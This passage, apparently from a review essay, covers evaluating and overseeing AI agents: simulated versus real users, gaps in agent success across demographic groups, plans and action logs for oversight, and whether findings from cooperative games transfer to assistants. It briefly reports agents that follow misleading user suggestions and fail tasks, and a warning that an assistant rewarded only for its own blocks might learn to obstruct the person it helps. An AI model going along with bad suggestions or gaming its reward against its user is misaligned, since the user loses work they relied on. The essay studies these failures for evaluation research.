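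A smaller trial found that simulators can also be too pessimistic. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria try 18 retail tasks with a GPT-4o agent. The agent succeeded with Americans 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks where it had failed all five runs with a simulated user, and 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five.

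Part of the improvement on the hardest tasks may be regression to the mean, because the researchers chose tasks that the agent had failed in every simulated run. Regression to the mean can't easily explain the drop on the moderate tasks, because the agent's average with simulated users was already above 60 per cent.

The agent also worked better with some people than others. It succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the gap was nearly 19 points. Seshadri and colleagues found no significant differences between countries. Averaging over all users can hide such gaps, as the average Hanabi score hid the difference between beginners and experts.

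Checking whether a simulator is realistic is also hard. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as accepting broken work or pursuing a different goal. Four existing sets of checks caught at most six of the ten. None detected a user who favoured one agent, although this changed the agents' rankings. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, which is less impressive because they had also chosen the faults. When they compared six simulators using 351 real work sessions, no single simulator was best at all three of ranking agents, matching users' overall behaviour and reproducing individual users.

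Language models also tend to predict that people will do what they say. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people talk with an agent before each round of a game and then choose whether to cooperate. Eight language models tried to predict these choices. Reading the conversation improved their predictions when people did what they had said they would, and made them worse when people did something else.

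### Do plans and progress reports help people see what is coming?

Many agents show a plan before they start, a list of actions as they work and a summary at the end. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers watched the agents and reviewed their work, but also set limits in advance and planned the work with them. Mistaken expectations are easiest to correct before the work starts.

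Planning first seems to improve how people feel about working with an agent. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) describes a trial in which 24 people used a spreadsheet agent with a planning mode. The planning mode changed how they exchanged information with the agent and improved their opinion of the collaboration.

The evidence on records of an agent's actions is less encouraging. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people found existing records long and tiring to read, and missed small but important errors. Twelve people then tried a new display meant to make errors easier to find. They found errors faster, but when they missed one, they were more confident that the agent was right. A clearer display could therefore make the remaining mistakes more dangerous, though the study is too small to settle this.

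People may not notice when they start supervising an AI less carefully. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 12 people could describe times when this had happened, but they had not always recognised it at the time. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), people using commercial agents for the first time often didn't even understand when or why they had to take over.

Longer reports are unlikely to solve this. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) proposes that a robot tell the user whatever most reduces the gap between its plan and what the user expects. In the shop example, "I'll also overwrite the stored prices" would be more useful than a list of every file the assistant plans to open.

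These trials measured speed, confidence and how people felt about working together. They didn't directly measure how well users could predict the agent's actions. Researchers could test this by pausing an agent and asking the user what it will do next. They would also need to check whether the agent follows its announced plan, which the talking Overcooked agent did not always do.

### A clear plan for the wrong goal

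Even an agent whose behaviour is perfectly legible can misunderstand what the user wants. Legibility helps the user infer the goal the agent is working towards, but it does not make that goal match the user's.

Suppose the coding assistant announces that it will round every stored price from four decimals to two. The shop owner understands and approves the plan, and the assistant follows it exactly. But nobody remembered that the tax calculation needs all four decimals, so the result is wrong even though the owner knew what the assistant would do.

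Legibility gives people a chance to catch a mistake. When a robot arm swings wide towards the right-hand cup, someone who wanted the left-hand one can stop it early if they are watching and able to intervene. But if the owner doesn't know about the tax calculation, they won't see the problem even in a very clear plan.

An agent can also be easy to predict because it does whatever the user suggests. *XYEval* tests agents when the user suggests a misleading way to solve the problem. With these suggestions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on airline tasks fell from 84 to 44 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 86 to 64. In telecom the drop was much smaller for most models, and Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better with the suggestions than without them. Agents that followed bad suggestions caused similar problems in Honor of Kings.

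### The case for transfer and the case against

The best argument that the findings carry over is that methods and problems from the games have already appeared elsewhere. A model of human play developed for Diplomacy helped train an assistant that worked with strangers in Minecraft. Agents that do well with simulated users often do worse with people, just as Hanabi agents do worse with unfamiliar partners. People also make up for assistants' mistakes, as they do for AI teammates in the games. The games are simpler than real work, so an agent that can't adapt to a stranger when both know the goal seems unlikely to do so when only one of them knows it.

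The case for applying these findings to assistants is weaker than it looks, because users, unlike Hanabi players, can explain what they want. Many of the failures in Hanabi came from agents that invented their own codes in self-play. Language models learn from human writing, so they already share many conventions with their users. They improved greatly on the telecom tasks, and nothing suggests that they needed Other-Play or off-belief learning. Most of the game methods also assume that everyone knows the goal, but working out what a user wants is often the hardest part of helping them. AssistanceZero addresses that problem, but it was tested in another game with an exact score.

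The case against is stronger for particular training methods than for the lessons about testing.

Of the training methods, human-regularised play has the best evidence of carrying over to assistants, since piKL produced the most useful simulated people in Minecraft. Training with varied partners could also carry over if developers can simulate a realistic range of users, but current simulated users are too cooperative and too alike. Other-Play looks much less practical, because nobody can list all the symmetries of an open conversation. First-level off-belief learning would be a poor way to interpret requests, because an assistant using it would take "Can you run the tests?" literally, as only a question about its abilities.

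Cross-play is an easy measure to adapt, since developers can keep the agent fixed and change the simulated user. Comparing an agent's stated plan with its later actions should be easier for coding agents than it was for Cicero, because their actions leave detailed logs. Scores carry over less well, because a database check can differ from the user's judgement and a reward can encourage the wrong behaviour. When Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded their assistant only for its own blocks, they warned that it might learn to stop the person from building.

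The warnings carry over best. Success with one kind of partner doesn't guarantee success with people, and a finished task doesn't show that the agent communicated well. Based on their trial with 451 people, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain, and reporting whether the agents' ranking stays the same.
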